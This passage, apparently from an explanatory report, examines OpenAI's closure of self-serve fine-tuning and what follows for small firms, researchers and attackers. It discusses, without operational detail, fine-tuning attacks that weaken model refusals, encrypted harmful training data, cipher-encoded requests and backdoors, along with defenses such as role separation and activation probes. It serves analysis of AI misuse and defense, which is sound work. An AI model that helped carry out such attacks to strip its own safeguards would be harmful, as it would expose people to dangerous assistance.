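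Customers can add their own check by separating permission to train a model from permission to deploy it. In Microsoft Foundry, people with the user role can train a model, but only those with the owner role can deploy it, so one dishonest employee or stolen login would not be enough to deploy a corrupted model. This separation doesn't help when the whole organization is a front for an attacker, and a customer can remove it by creating a role with both permissions.

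### What small firms and researchers lose

Small firms bear much of the burden of OpenAI's closure. One customer in the thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* asks whether the money spent on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini will be wasted. Another, in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, uses a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters and says that prompts and document retrieval cannot produce a consistent enough personality. These are only individual complaints, but they describe a use that OpenAI's explanation does not cover.

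Customers cannot easily move elsewhere. Microsoft's deadline for new GPT-4o fine-tuning customers passed five weeks before OpenAI announced the closure of self-serve fine-tuning. Digital Matters adds that customers have no OpenAI model left to retrain on, and that the last weeks before the January shutdown fall over Christmas and New Year.

Large companies have more options. Sawers cites Laurie Voss of the software company Arize, who argues that a small elite with its own specialists and computing clusters is training models more than ever, while everyone else works on prompts and tools. OpenAI has also built custom models with individual customers, including the legal software company Harvey. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* describes the typical customer for a fully custom model as having millions of examples. The closure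 notice concerns self-serve fine-tuning and does not mention these partnerships. If they continue, they amount to strict access control, since few small firms could qualify.

Researchers lose a way to test defenses on commercial models. Egler and colleagues trained all their test models through OpenAI's service, so nobody outside OpenAI will be able to repeat their study there after January 14. The CIFR researchers used an open Llama model instead, but results on open models may not carry over to larger commercial ones. A provider could reduce the loss by giving vetted researchers supervised access to fine-tuning.

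### Whether attackers would use open models instead

An attacker who cannot fine-tune a hosted model can download an open one. No provider then screens the training data, so the attacker can train on harmful examples without encrypting them. This limits how much safety a provider can gain by restricting fine-tuning.

The gain from blocking an attack on a hosted model depends on how far that model is ahead of the best open model. Suppose a fine-tuned hosted model could help with 50 out of 100 dangerous tasks, and the best open model could help with 45 of those 50. Blocking the attack would then keep at most 5 tasks out of the attacker's reach. If the open model could help with only 20 of the 50, blocking the attack would keep up to 30 out of reach.

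By this reasoning, closing fine-tuning on GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, probably adds little protection against a skilled attacker, who can use a newer open model instead. Restricting GPT-5 or a newer model is likely to matter more. There is no capability gap for Llama 4 Scout, because anyone can download the same model that Microsoft hosts.

The comparison leaves out convenience. An attacker who uses a large open model has to find enough hardware to run it and set up the training, while a hosted service requires only a file and a payment. Access limits may therefore stop people with harmful intentions but little technical skill, even when open models are nearly as capable.

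Closing a hosted fine-tuning service also sends some honest customers to open models, where they lose the provider's safety test and monitoring. If training on harmless data weakens their model's refusals, they may not find out.

### Encoded misuse without fine-tuning

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports that some newer commercial models can be misused through encoded requests without any fine-tuning. If so, a provider that closes its fine-tuning service still has to deal with these requests. It would have no training file to screen and no fine-tuned model to audit, so it would have to rely on methods that monitor ordinary use, such as activation probes. Limits on fine-tuning would still help against attacks that depend on a lasting change to the model, such as a backdoor in a product that other people use.
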